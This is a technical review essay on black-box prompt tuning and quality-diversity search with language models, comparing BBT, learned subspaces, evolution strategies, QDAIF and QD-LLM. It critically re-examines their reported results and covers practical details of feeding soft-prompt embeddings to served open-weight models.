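A random subspace uses no knowledge of the task. *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* (2021) instead learned a subspace from many tasks and found that it worked better than a random one, especially with few dimensions. *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2023) combined subspace learning with evolution.

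The method learns both *A* and p₀ from source tasks that resemble the target. In each round, it picks two source tasks and uses 16 gradient steps to find a good *z* for each. It then adjusts *A* and p₀ so that the resulting prompts do better on fresh examples from the same tasks. After training, *A* and p₀ stay fixed, and for the target task CMA-ES searches 500 dimensions with 8,000 calls. Like *BBTv2*, the method uses vectors at every layer, but a single *z* controls them all.

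On MR, a film-review dataset, this reached 88.0% accuracy with BERT-base, compared with 85.5% for the better of two *BBTv2* runs. But the learned starting prompt already scored 87.0% before any evolution, so the search added only one point, and most of the benefit here came from the earlier gradient training. Replacing CMA-ES with a different evolution strategy gave 88.1%.

Evolution contributed more when the model had to write text. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-2 turn facts about restaurants into sentences, and the search raised the BLEU score from 35.7 to 49.1. *BBTv2* reached at most 41.9, even though it also started from a prompt pretrained on related tasks. Both scored well below prefix tuning with gradients, which reached 57.3. This is one of the few results in this literature on generating text, and the output is still short and closely tied to its input.

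A learned subspace can also reduce accuracy if it comes from the wrong source tasks. When Zheng and colleagues learned it from tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on MR fell from 88.0% to 73.2%. With paraphrase tasks, it fell to 67.3%. Learning the subspace also requires gradient access, so the approach suits a company that prepares subspaces for its customers better than a customer working alone.

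*CBP-Tuning* (2025) criticized plain BBT for a different reason, judging it inadequate for adapting a general model to individual users, and proposed a two-stage method instead.

### Does a prompt need a subspace at all?

Cai and colleagues accept that only a few directions matter for soft prompts but reject random subspaces. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension directly by sampling 5,000 random text prompts, converting them to embeddings, and computing the gradient of the loss at each one. They used gradients only for this analysis, to see how many different directions of improvement there were.

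The estimate depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. If points are spread along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in twice as many neighbours. On a plane, it takes in four times as many, and in *m* dimensions 2^m times as many. In high dimensions, therefore, most neighbours within a given radius lie close to its outer edge. Let T_j be the distance from one gradient to its *j*th nearest neighbour. The estimate at that gradient is

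1 / [average of log(T_k/T_j) for j = 1, …, k − 1]

and Cai and colleagues average it over all 5,000 gradients. Across seven tasks, the result levelled off at about 250. It did not keep growing as they lengthened the prompt from 5 to 100 vectors.

The true dimension may be higher than 250, because estimates of this kind come out too low when the dimension is high and the sample is small. For 5,000 random directions in 51,200 dimensions, the same formula would give several hundred to about a thousand instead of 51,200. With random directions, the estimate would also keep rising as the prompt got longer. The observed estimate levels off, which is better evidence of low-dimensional structure than the figure of 250.

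This also differs from the random-subspace estimate. A winding road is one-dimensional, because a single number fixes your position along it, but no straight line contains the whole road. Similarly, the useful directions at each prompt could span few dimensions but change as the prompt changes, so a flat subspace chosen at the start could miss many of them.

Cai and colleagues tested this by running CMA-ES in the full space and in BBT's 500-dimensional subspace, from the same starting prompts. They shortened the prompt to five vectors, or 5,120 coordinates, to keep the full covariance matrix manageable. The full-space search reached a lower training loss on all seven tasks, even though the shorter prompt should have favoured BBT, whose 500 dimensions now made up about 10% of the space instead of 1%. The full-space loss was 0.0051 on film reviews, compared with 0.0100 for BBT, and 0.2479 on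 MNLI, compared with 0.2738.

Cai and colleagues also found that the two searches ended about equally far from the starting prompt, and that their final prompts were about 1.4 times that distance apart. They conclude that repairing BBT's solution afterwards could take more effort than searching the full space from the beginning.

But 1.4 is roughly √2, the distance between the ends of two equally long steps at right angles. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so we would expect this value if the searches had found different solutions, whether or not one was better. The evidence against random subspaces is therefore the difference in loss, which was measured only on training examples.

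### Faster step-size changes in the full space

Full-space CMA-ES remains impractical for a 50-vector prompt, so Cai and colleagues used the simpler strategies from the previous section, which keep one step size for all directions. They changed the damping constant τ. Its standard value, √(2 × 51,200) = 320, allows typical step-size changes of only 0.3%. Replacing the 51,200 dimensions with an intrinsic dimension of 500 gives τ = √(2 × 500) = 31.6 and a typical change of about 3.2%.

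The difference matters when the budget is small. A budget of 5,000 evaluations with 20 variants per generation allows 250 generations. If the surviving variants in every generation had step sizes one typical change smaller than their parent's, halving the step size would take about 222 generations with the standard setting but only 22 with the new one.

In tests of values from 50 to 1,000, performance was stable above about 250, and Cai and colleagues chose 500 to leave a safety margin and match BBT. The (1+1)-ES, which has one variant at a time, reduced the loss quickly at first but got stuck on some tasks. The self-adaptive ES was steadier and matched BBT's training loss on most tasks within the budget.

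### Fitting the examples too well

Changing the step size faster made the self-adaptive ES more efficient at lowering the training loss, but its prompts tended to do slightly worse on new examples. This version scored lower than BBT on five of the seven test sets, tied on one and scored higher on one. It also scored lower than the same ES with the standard damping on five.

Most of these tasks have two labels, so the search had only 32 training examples to set 51,200 numbers. Many prompts can fit so few examples without capturing the task. Random subspaces limit this overfitting by excluding most prompts, including good ones. *Make Prompt-based Black-Box Tuning Colorful* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage search to reduce it, among other changes to BBT.

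Cai and colleagues instead added the label-probability penalty described earlier, which they call confidence regularisation. Without it, the label the model chose on MRPC had an average probability of 0.17% and ranked about 302nd in the vocabulary. With it, the chosen label had an average probability of 47% and ranked about 17th.

The table gives their results for RoBERTa-Large. Here β is the strength of the penalty, and "full-space ES" is the self-adaptive version with faster step-size changes.

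| Task and measure | BBT | Full-space ES | Penalty, β = 1 | Penalty, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC: same meaning? (F1) | 77.33 | 77.33 | 78.58 | 81.36 |
| QQP: same question? (F1) | 51.09 | 50.93 | 54.05 | 54.05 |
| MNLI: does it follow? (accuracy) | 46.48 | 46.42 | 52.04 | 52.44 |
| RTE: does it follow? (accuracy) | 54.30 | 53.86 | 58.56 | 58.56 |
| QNLI: does it answer the question? (accuracy) | 54.30 | 52.88 | 52.76 | 59.86 |
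| SST-2: film reviews (accuracy) | 88.03 | 86.83 | 90.37 | 90.37 |
| CoLA: is it grammatical? (correlation) | 3.94 | 4.56 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

With the best β for each task, the full-space ES beats BBT on all seven. But that column overstates the improvement, because it reports the highest of five test results per task and a user wouldn't know in advance which β would do best. The best values ranged from 0.01 for QNLI to 100 for MNLI, and a poor choice of β = 100 lowered the film-review score to 77.80%. With β = 1 on every task, which is a fairer comparison, the ES still beats BBT on six of the seven.

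The experiments don't show whether the improvement comes from searching the full space, because Cai and colleagues didn't run BBT with the penalty. The penalty raised their finite-difference method's film-review accuracy from 86.74% to 89.29%, so it might well have helped BBT too. The step size is another possible explanation. Without the penalty, the ES started at 1/√3, or about 0.58, to match the size of BBT's first moves. With the penalty, it started at 0.01, which Cai and colleagues chose after searching for a good value. The smaller initial steps could account for some of the gain.

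Higher confidence doesn't fully explain the gain either. In a separate diagnostic run on QNLI, the penalty added nearly six points, but the average probability of the chosen label rose only from 0.34% to 0.36%.

### When always answering "yes" does as well

MRPC and QQP use F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall (R), the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. The formula is 2PR/(P + R). The figures in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* show that 68.4% of the MRPC development examples have the answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have a precision of 0.684 and a recall of 1, and score 81.2. On QQP, where 36.8% of the answers are "yes", it would score 53.8.

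These are very close to the best regularised scores of 81.36 and 54.05. If Cai and colleagues tested on these development sets, which is common because the official test answers are private, the penalty may have led the model to output "yes" almost every time. *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark that includes both tasks, reports accuracy alongside F1 because the classes are unbalanced, but Cai and colleagues report only F1.

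The same baseline undermines earlier MRPC results. Sun and colleagues did test on the development set, and no method in the BBT or BBTv2 comparisons reached the baseline's 81.2, not even full fine-tuning, which scored 77.35.

Some of the unregularised scores are suspicious for another reason. On MRPC, BBT and four versions of the full-space ES each scored exactly 77.33 in all five runs. On MNLI, the finite-difference method and three of those four versions all scored 46.42 with a spread of 1.28. Searches that led to different predictions would hardly ever match this exactly. More likely, these searches left the model's predictions unchanged, perhaps because no new prompt beat the starting prompt on the validation examples. For these tasks, the comparison provides little evidence about which search is better.

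Cai and colleagues repeated the main comparison on OPT-6.7B, a left-to-right model about 19 times as large as RoBERTa-Large, with prompts of ten vectors. The regularised self-adaptive ES beat BBT on six of seven tasks. The largest gain was on MRPC, from 57.33 to 80.18, but the higher score is again close to that for always answering "yes". On MNLI both methods scored near the 33% expected from guessing among three labels (33.54% against 32.92%), and on QNLI they differed by only 0.24 points. The most convincing gain was on film reviews, from 81.22% to 86.17%. The regularised (1+1)-ES scored only 71.88% on film reviews and did worse than BBT on five of the seven tasks, so searching the full space worked well on this larger model only with a population of variants.

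## Evolving a collection of prompts for different behaviours

The searches described so far look for a single best prompt. That suits classification, where the better prompt is the one that gets more labels right. But people often want several good outputs of different kinds, such as a recursive program and an iterative one for the same problem, or a story that ends happily and one that ends in tragedy. A search for the highest score doesn't reward finding both, and it usually returns slight variations on whatever scored best.

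The missing kind of solution is hard to reward directly. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes simulated soft robots whose evolved designs rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. A bonus for using bone could easily have produced too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount in advance. The researchers wanted to find the best robot at each level of bone. Quality-diversity search suits this goal because it looks for the best solution of every kind in a single run.

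### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, needs a behaviour descriptor as well as a fitness. The descriptor is a short list of numbers that describe what kind of output a candidate produced, separately from how good it was. The user divides the range of each number into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The archive stores at most one candidate per cell, the best found there so far, and this candidate is that cell's elite. After a few random candidates to start with, the algorithm repeats three steps:

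1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
2. Measure the copy's fitness and behaviour.
3. Store the copy if the cell for its behaviour is empty or if it beats the elite there. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose a model writes film summaries, and the descriptor records whether each one is short or long and serious or playful. That makes four cells. Five candidates arrive in this order:

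| Candidate | Cell | Fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short, serious | 0.6 | fills the cell |
| B | long, playful | 0.3 | fills the cell |
| C | short, serious | 0.5 | discarded, because A is better |
| D | short, playful | 0.4 | fills the cell |
| E | long, playful | 0.7 | replaces B |

Three of the four cells now hold an elite. Coverage is the share of cells filled, here 0.75. The QD-Score, the main measure that Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use to compare algorithms, adds up the fitness of the elites and counts an empty cell as zero:

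QD-Score = Σ f(elite in cell c), over all filled cells c

The example scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.7. Filling the last cell or finding a better short, playful summary would raise the score. *GAE* (2026) points out that the QD-Score can never fall if each candidate always gets the same fitness, because the archive only accepts improvements. That guarantee doesn't hold for sampled text, since a candidate that scored well by luck may score lower when measured again.

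An ordinary search would have discarded D, because A and C both beat it. MAP-Elites keeps D because candidates compete only within their own cell. This can help to find good solutions as well as varied ones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of some of their elites and found that these lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, so a mediocre solution of one kind can lead to an excellent solution of another. In a test with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns, MAP-Elites found a better network than an evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the single best one. Mouret and Clune describe these data as preliminary.

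Coverage alone doesn't show how well a search worked. A cell may be empty because the search missed it or because no candidate could fill it, as when a cell requires a height and weight that no robot could combine. A search can also fill every cell but store many poor candidates. Pugh and colleagues evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes, using 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-Score of 1,024,000. Three of their MAP-Elites runs filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of the stored robots never got out of a dead end near the start.

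### Deciding what counts as different

The descriptor determines what the search will collect, and the obvious choice isn't always the best one. Pugh and colleagues wanted robots that faced in different directions during a run. In their hardest maze, searching for variety in direction worked worse than searching for variety in final position, even though the QD-Score counted only variety in direction. A robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit, but robots can face every possible sequence of directions without getting anywhere. Searches that used both descriptors did consistently well. The comparison is fair because every method's results went into the same set of cells, whichever descriptor guided the search.

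More detailed descriptors also need more cells. With ten intervals per number, a descriptor of two numbers needs 100 cells and one of six needs a million. The cell boundaries are also arbitrary, so Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose measures that don't divide the descriptor space into cells. The right level of coverage depends on the problem. *HMACE* (2026), which evolves solution methods for optimisation problems, found that the methods for planning a salesman's route fell in a fairly narrow band of behaviours, while those for scheduling were spread widely.

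For text, qualities such as genre or mood have to be turned into numbers. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this. Its method, QDAIF, evolves the text itself. One model writes a new text from examples in the archive, and another judges the text's quality and its genre or mood. To place a story between romance and horror, for instance, QDAIF compares the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two answers. The experiments ran for 2,000 iterations with archives of 20 or 100 cells.

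QDAIF clearly beat every alternative on opinion pieces and short stories when the AI judge scored them, but human readers saw much less difference. On a version of the QD-Score based on human ratings, QDAIF got 0.772, while sampling from a fixed prompt with three examples got 0.767 and had higher average quality. Bradley and colleagues also found that the judge's ratings matched people's less closely among the texts it rated most highly. They suspect that the search had found phrasings that scored well with the judge but not with readers, which is a risk for any search that uses an AI judge's scores as its fitness.

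A descriptor also leaves out any quality it doesn't measure. When Bradley and colleagues asked for stories about a spy and a politician that varied in which one was the hero, many of the stories neglected how the two characters interacted. Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, learned a robot's descriptor automatically from its behaviour instead of designing it by hand, but that method would need substantial changes to handle text.

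### How QD-LLM makes a new candidate

QD-LLM, which Guo, Wu and Yiu published in May 2026, adds soft prompts to this kind of search. Each archive entry pairs a text with the soft prompt that helped produce it. Each soft prompt has eight vectors, which at the stated width of 4,096 gives 32,768 numbers to evolve.

The initial soft prompts are random draws from a bell curve centred on the average embedding in the model's vocabulary. The archive has no regular grid. It has a set of centres taken from a collection of reference texts, and each new text belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The search then repeats these steps:

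1. Pick a parent at random from the filled cells.
2. Produce a new soft prompt by crossover (30% of the time), targeted mutation (35%) or exploratory mutation.
3. Generate a new text with it.
4. Measure the text's fitness and descriptor, and find its cell.
5. Store the new pair if the cell is empty or if its median fitness beats that of the current elite.

The descriptor combines semantic features, which represent what the text means and have a weight of 0.6, with explicit features designed for the task. For programs, the cells can separate solutions that use a loop from those that use recursion or a library function. The search can also add a new centre if a text is unusually far from all existing centres. It adjusts the mutation strength to aim for one success in five, the same target as in the (1+1)-ES.

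Crossover mixes two parents' soft prompts:

p′ = βp₁ + (1 − β)p₂, with β drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7

*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) gives one reason to expect this to work. It argues that elites with very different behaviours often have a lot in common, so they occupy a small part of the search space. If so, a point between two elites is more likely to be good than a random point. But QD-LLM's crossover also gives the model both parents' texts and asks it to combine them, so a good offspring may result more from that request than from averaging the vectors.

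Exploratory mutation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate, and the model then writes a new text.

Targeted mutation tries to steer towards a sparsely filled part of the archive. It first uses finite differences to estimate how the output's behaviour changes with the soft prompt. It shifts the prompt by 0.01 in each of eight random directions, generates a text each time, and compares the eight descriptors with the one from the unshifted prompt, which takes nine outputs in total. It then moves the prompt in the combination of directions that seems to lead towards the target.

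This estimate is likely to be poor. A shift of total length 0.01, spread over 32,768 coordinates, changes each of them by about 0.00006, while an exploratory mutation has a total length of about 18. Such a small shift will often leave the text unchanged, which makes the estimated slope zero. If the model samples its words at random, the text may well change, but mostly by chance rather than because of the shift, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies this chance difference by 100. Even without noise, eight random directions would capture only about 1.6% of the length of a typical gradient in 32,768 dimensions.

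To cope with random variation, QD-LLM evaluates each entry three times, compares medians, and regularly re-evaluates 10% of the elites. Repeating evaluations makes sense if the model writes a new text each time, but it adds little if the search re-evaluates a stored program, which will normally pass or fail the same tests every time.

The soft prompt stored next to a recursive program helped to produce that program once, but that might have been luck. Whether it produces recursive programs reliably matters to anyone who wants a collection of prompts and not just texts. None of Guo, Wu and Yiu's five research questions covers whether a stored soft prompt gives the same kind of output again, on the same problem or a new one.

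### Results on programming problems

The main experiment used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests. A program's fitness was 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. Guo, Wu and Yiu gave each method a budget of 500 evaluations and ran it 30 times. The closest competitors were QDAIF and an adapted form of CMA-ME. CMA-ME, which comes from *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* by Fontaine, Togelius and colleagues (2019), runs several CMA-ES searches and puts all their candidates into one MAP-Elites archive.

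| Method | QD-Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MAP-Elites | 13.8 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 14.2 | 0.19 |
| EvoPrompt | 17.2 | 0.21 |
| QDAIF | 18.6 | 0.28 |
| CMA-ME, adapted to soft prompts | 19.8 | 0.30 |
| QD-LLM without prompt evolution | 22.1 | 0.35 |
| QD-LLM without targeted mutation | 23.5 | 0.37 |
| QD-LLM | 26.3 | 0.41 |

QD-LLM's score is 41% higher than QDAIF's and 33% higher than CMA-ME's. By one measure, its archives also contained more varied programs, with recursive solutions in 23% of filled cells, compared with 8% for QDAIF. Its lead was similar in two other tests. QD-LLM scored 58.7 against QDAIF's 42.1 on MBPP, a larger set of 974 Python problems, and 27.1 against the best competitor's 20.2 on HumanEval with Mistral Large, another open-weight model.

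Prompt evolution explains only part of QD-LLM's 7.7-point lead over QDAIF. Removing it lowered QD-LLM's score by 4.2 points to 22.1, still 3.5 points above QDAIF. Using random soft prompts that never evolved lowered the score further, to 20.8, so adding arbitrary vectors seems to do harm.

The descriptor made at least as much difference. The score fell to 21.4 with semantic features alone and to 19.2 with explicit features alone. (Guo, Wu and Yiu swap these results in their discussion, attributing the smaller loss to removing the semantic features.) Removing crossover lowered the score to 24.1. Variety can also come from using several different language models in the search. *DEI* (2026) reports that this achieved a higher QD-Score and coverage than using copies of a single model with the same budget.

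Because the descriptor matters, the comparison with CMA-ME may be unfair. Guo, Wu and Yiu say their CMA-ME baseline lacked the combined descriptor. If they scored each method in cells based on its own descriptor, which Pugh and colleagues did not do, part of the gap between the methods may come from differences in the cells rather than in the programs.

The competing methods were also tested under difficult conditions. A full covariance matrix for 32,768 coordinates has more than a billion entries, and CMA-ME was given 500 evaluations. QDAIF ran for a quarter of its original number of iterations, with at least ten times as many cells. The comparison also leaves out a simpler alternative that Bradley and colleagues had tested, which is to ask the model directly for the desired output. When they evolved poems with GPT-4, requesting a randomly chosen genre and tone each time did about as well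 as the best version of QDAIF. For programs, the equivalent would be a text prompt that asks for a recursive solution.

The statistics are weaker than they look. A pairwise test over the 30 runs gives QD-LLM a clear advantage over the best competitor. Guo, Wu and Yiu also compared the methods' average ranks across benchmarks, which were 1.00 for QD-LLM, 2.38 for CMA-ME and 2.75 for QDAIF. A difference had to exceed 2.12 to be significant. They conclude that QD-LLM significantly beats everything except CMA-ME, but the difference between QD-LLM and QDAIF is 1.75, which is also too small. The average ranks of the eight methods should add up to 36, but the reported ranks add up to 35.02. Guo, Wu and Yiu also chose the settings using 20% of HumanEval and then reported results on all 164 problems, which could slightly favour their own method.

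### Stories, test cases and training data

The experiments on creative writing are more relevant to open-ended behaviour. They used 200 prompts from ROCStories (a collection of very short stories) and 100 writing prompts from Reddit. GPT-4 scored each text for coherence, fluency and relevance. QD-LLM reached a QD-Score of 63.3 and a coverage of 0.52, compared with 44.8 and 0.37 for QDAIF, and 46.2 and 0.39 for CMA-ME.

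It also had the lowest Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the texts in a collection overlap in wording, at 0.28 compared with 0.40 for QDAIF. Self-BLEU is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the descriptor or on where the cells are. The quality scores are harder to trust. GPT-4's ratings correlated well with 300 human annotations (0.84), but ratings can correlate well overall and still agree poorly at the top of the range. Bradley and colleagues found poor agreement there, and that is where a search concentrates. The ablations cover only HumanEval, so nobody knows how much the soft prompts contributed to the stories.

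Guo, Wu and Yiu then tested whether varied programs are useful by using the archives to generate test inputs for 50 functions outside HumanEval. They counted how many unusual cases, such as empty inputs or negative numbers, those inputs covered. QD-LLM's archives averaged 4.2 cases per function and QDAIF's averaged 3.1. Recursive solutions were particularly good at exposing mistakes in how a function handles its simplest input.

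They also fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a smaller model for programming, on 500 solutions from each method. It solved 68.2% of held-out HumanEval problems after training on QD-LLM's solutions and 63.0% after training on QDAIF's. They describe this as 8.3% higher accuracy, which is a relative figure; the difference is 5.2 percentage points. That would be eight or nine problems out of all 164, and fewer on the held-out part. Variety may explain the difference, as they suggest, but the two sets could also differ in how many programs were correct.

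### A coverage theorem that fails

Guo, Wu and Yiu support their combined descriptor with a theorem about covering numbers. *Covering numbers of metric spaces* (2026) defines the covering number of a set as the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together cover it. A large covering number means that the space has room for many clearly different behaviours. According to the theorem, the covering number of the combined space is at least the product of the covering numbers of its two parts, divided by e^I, where I is the mutual information between the parts, a measure of how much you can learn about one from the other. If the parts are independent, I is zero and, according to the proof, the covering number equals the product.

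A simple case shows that this is wrong. Suppose there are two parts, each a number between 0 and 1 chosen independently, so the combined space is a square with sides of length 1, and the radius is 0.6. The theorem uses an adjusted radius for the parts, and the natural choice is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, because two errors of that size combine to give 0.6. A ball of that radius covers a length of only 0.85, so each part needs two balls and the product is four. But two discs of radius 0.6 can cover the square. With one disc at the centre of the left half and the other at the centre of the right half, no point is more than 0.56 from the nearest centre.

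The claim still fails if the full radius of 0.6 is used for the parts. One ball then covers each part, so the product is one, but a single disc can't cover the square, because the square's corners are 0.71 from its center.

*Fundamental limitations for measurements in quantum many-body systems* (2018) proves two weaker statements for the case where the distance between two points is the larger of their distances in the two parts. The product of the parts' covering numbers is then an upper limit on the covering number of the combined space. It is also a lower limit, but only if the balls for the parts have twice the radius. In the example, that lower limit is one ball, which is correct but not very informative. *Covering numbers of metric spaces* proves that the combined space needs at least as many balls as either part, so adding features never makes the space smaller, which is a much weaker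 claim than that it multiplies the size.

Guo, Wu and Yiu's measurements don't fit their formula either. The formula uses the mutual information I, but they report a normalised value, 0.08 for HumanEval, which is I divided by the smaller of the two parts' entropies (entropy measures how spread out a part's values are). They then calculate e^I as about 1.08, as though I itself were 0.08. If the smaller entropy were 5, I would be 0.4 and e^I would be about 1.5.

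The experimental scores don't depend on any of this. Even a correct theorem of this kind would describe the size of the descriptor space, not how much of it a search can reach. The case for combining semantic and explicit features therefore depends on the ablations.

### Calls, cells and coordinates

Some of the experimental figures are also hard to reconcile, starting with the number of model calls. QD-LLM uses targeted mutation in 35% of its steps, or 175 times over 500 steps. Each targeted mutation takes nine model runs, for a total of 1,575. Adding one run per step for the new text brings the total to 2,075. Yet the comparison of methods lists 590 calls for QD-LLM, close to the 580 for CMA-ME and 620 for QDAIF. Even if each set of nine runs were batched and counted as one call, the total would be 675.

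If the total was 590 calls, the search could have taken only about 142 steps. If it was 2,075, QD-LLM used more than three times as much computation as its competitors, and the claim that it is cheaper would also be wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu report 2.62 points of QD-Score per dollar and describe this as 44% better than the baselines, but 44% is the margin over ordinary sampling. The margin over CMA-ME, the most economical competitor, is 30%. At the same price per call, 2,075 calls would cost about $35 and yield about 0.75 points per dollar, less than any of the baselines.

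The coverage figure has a similar problem. In an archive of 1,024 cells, a coverage of 0.41 means about 420 filled cells. Each needs at least one output, so 84% of the 500 evaluations would have to fill a new cell. Even if every output landed in a cell at random, 500 outputs would fill only about 396. Language models normally repeat themselves much more than that, which is the problem QD-LLM is meant to solve. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses a language model with MAP-Elites, 30 candidates typically filled 15 to 20 cells. New cells get harder to find as an archive fills. Pugh and colleagues used 250,000 evaluations for an archive of 1,024 cells. Putting solutions to all 164 problems into one archive would make 420 cells easier to reach, but coverage would then partly measure how varied the problems are.

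The QD-Score doesn't match 420 cells either. With pass/fail fitness, it is the number of cells that contain a working program, so 26.3 would mean about 26 working programs and nearly 400 broken ones.

The QD-Score and coverage make more sense if both are out of about 100. The QD-Score might be a percentage of all the cells, which would give QD-LLM 269 working programs in 420 filled cells. Or coverage might be the share of fillable cells, as Mouret and Clune define it. If about 100 cells could be filled, QD-LLM would have filled 41 of them, 26 with working programs. In both cases, about 64% of its stored programs work, the lowest share of any method in the comparison (66% for QDAIF and 75% for ordinary sampling), so its lead comes entirely from filling more cells. However, the percentage reading doesn't fit the stories, where the score of 63.3 is higher than the coverage of 52%, unless GPT-4's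 quality scores could exceed one.

The size of the soft prompt is also doubtful. Its vectors must be as wide as the model's embeddings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a width of 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a compressed copy of Mistral Large 2 gives 12,288. Eight vectors would therefore have 65,536 coordinates for the larger Llama model and 98,304 for Mistral, not the reported 32,768. An extra step to widen the vectors would explain the difference, but the published settings don't include one. The error may be only in the description, or the experiments may have used a smaller model than Guo, Wu and Yiu state.

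In the ablation without targeted mutation, QD-LLM didn't need the nine extra runs and still scored 23.5, compared with 19.8 for CMA-ME and 18.6 for QDAIF. Extra computation therefore can't explain its whole lead, provided that all the methods were scored in the same cells.

But by the same comparison, the soft prompts deserve less credit. The version without prompt evolution, which scored 22.1, presumably also lacked targeted mutation, since that operation changes only the vectors. If so, evolving the vectors by crossover and random mutation added just 1.4 points, and each score has a margin of error of about one point. The other 2.8 points came from targeted mutation, and it is unclear how much compute that operation needs.

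## Giving vectors directly to an open-weight model

Anyone running an open-weight model can give it whatever vectors a search proposes, as long as they are the same width as the model's own embeddings. A mismatch normally stops an experiment at the first request. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, lists this error and tells users to match the model's width. QD-LLM's published settings have such a mismatch, with soft-prompt vectors half as wide as the main model's embeddings.

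### From the optimiser to the output

Llama-3.1-8B has embeddings of width 4,096, so the optimiser handles an eight-vector soft prompt as a list of 32,768 numbers. Scoring one candidate takes four steps:

1. Cut the list into eight rows of 4,096 numbers.
2. Tokenize the question, look up its embeddings and join them to the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the combined block.
4. Turn the output into a fitness and return that number to the optimiser.

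The optimiser and the model can run in one program, as in QD-LLM, or the optimiser can send requests to a server such as vLLM. If the question and its formatting take 30 tokens, the block has 38 rows and occupies about 0.6 MB. Dynamo accepts up to 10 MB, which is a little over 600 rows of this width, so a long document won't fit.

The user's program also needs the model's embedding table for step 2. The example program in NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* guide for NIM, another of its serving products, loads a full second copy of the model to get the table, although the table alone would be enough.

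AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, which covers vLLM on Amazon's AI chips, shows that at each position the server uses either the embedding it looked up or the vector the user supplied. It always looks up the embeddings for tokens the model generates.

The same code converts the supplied vectors to the model's number format, which can erase small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values just below 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. If a finite-difference method shifts each coordinate by much less than this, rounding will undo most of the shifts.

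### Fitting the vectors into a chat template

Input to a chat model should follow a template, a set of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. vLLM's two routes for sending vectors handle the template differently.

On the Completions route, the server doesn't apply the chat template, so the user has to apply it, embed the resulting tokens and send the whole sequence, including the marker that opens the model's turn. To put a soft prompt at the start of the user's message, the program sends the opening markers, the soft vectors, the question and the closing markers, in that order. Without the template, the model will still produce an answer, but the search may partly optimize the soft vectors to compensate for the unfamiliar format.

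On the Chat Completions route, a message can mix text and blocks of vectors in any order. The server applies the chat template, reserves the right number of positions for each block and inserts the vectors. The vectors should contain only the message's content. If they also included the template, it would appear twice. Older vLLM documentation describes only the Completions route, so the chat route needs a recent version.

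A user can also easily lose the question by sending it as text alongside a soft prompt sent as vectors. A Completions request has a separate field for each, but NIM doesn't allow both in one request. Dynamo accepts both but ignores the text, so the search would score answers to a question that the model never received. The vLLM documentation says that embeddings are "returned first" when a request contains both, which suggests that vLLM treats them as two separate prompts. Sending the question and the soft prompt together as one block of vectors avoids the problem.

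The position of the soft prompt matters too. In a left-to-right model, a soft prompt placed after the system message (the developer's general instructions) can attend to that message, so editing the instructions later may change the soft prompt's effect. Putting the soft prompt at the front prevents this, but then unfamiliar vectors come before the tokens that normally open a conversation. Guo and colleagues put QD-LLM's vectors before the task's tokens and don't mention a template, although their Llama model was a chat version. It is safest to use the finished prompt with the same position and template as in the search.

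### How long the vectors should be

QD-LLM's exploratory mutation adds noise of 0.1 per coordinate, so the noise added to a vector of width 4,096 has a typical length of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unseen Bias* that the token embeddings of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with the same width, have an average length of 1.38. The noise is therefore about 4.6 times as long as a typical Qwen3-8B embedding.

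Adding it to such an embedding gives a vector of length 6.5 whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.21 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), which is closer to replacing the embedding than to adjusting it. QD-LLM's initial vectors have the same random spread, so they are also much longer than embeddings of this size, and one mutation turns them by about 45 degrees.

Li and colleagues don't give a figure for Llama-3-70B, QD-LLM's main model, but they found similar averages for Llama-3.2-3B (1.09) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.80). For Qwen3-8B, a mutation one tenth as long as a typical embedding would need a standard deviation of about 0.002.

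Excess length does less damage than one might expect, because most current models rescale each vector before a layer processes it. In the first layer, a vector of length 6.4 and one of length 1.38 that point the same way produce almost identical queries, keys and values. The difference appears afterwards, when the model adds the layer's output to the original, unscaled vector. If ‖h‖ is the vector's length, *C* is the length of the update and φ is the angle between them, the vector turns by an angle θ, where

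tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

An update of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns the typical embedding by 36 degrees but the longer vector by only 9. Long vectors therefore tend to keep their original direction through more layers.

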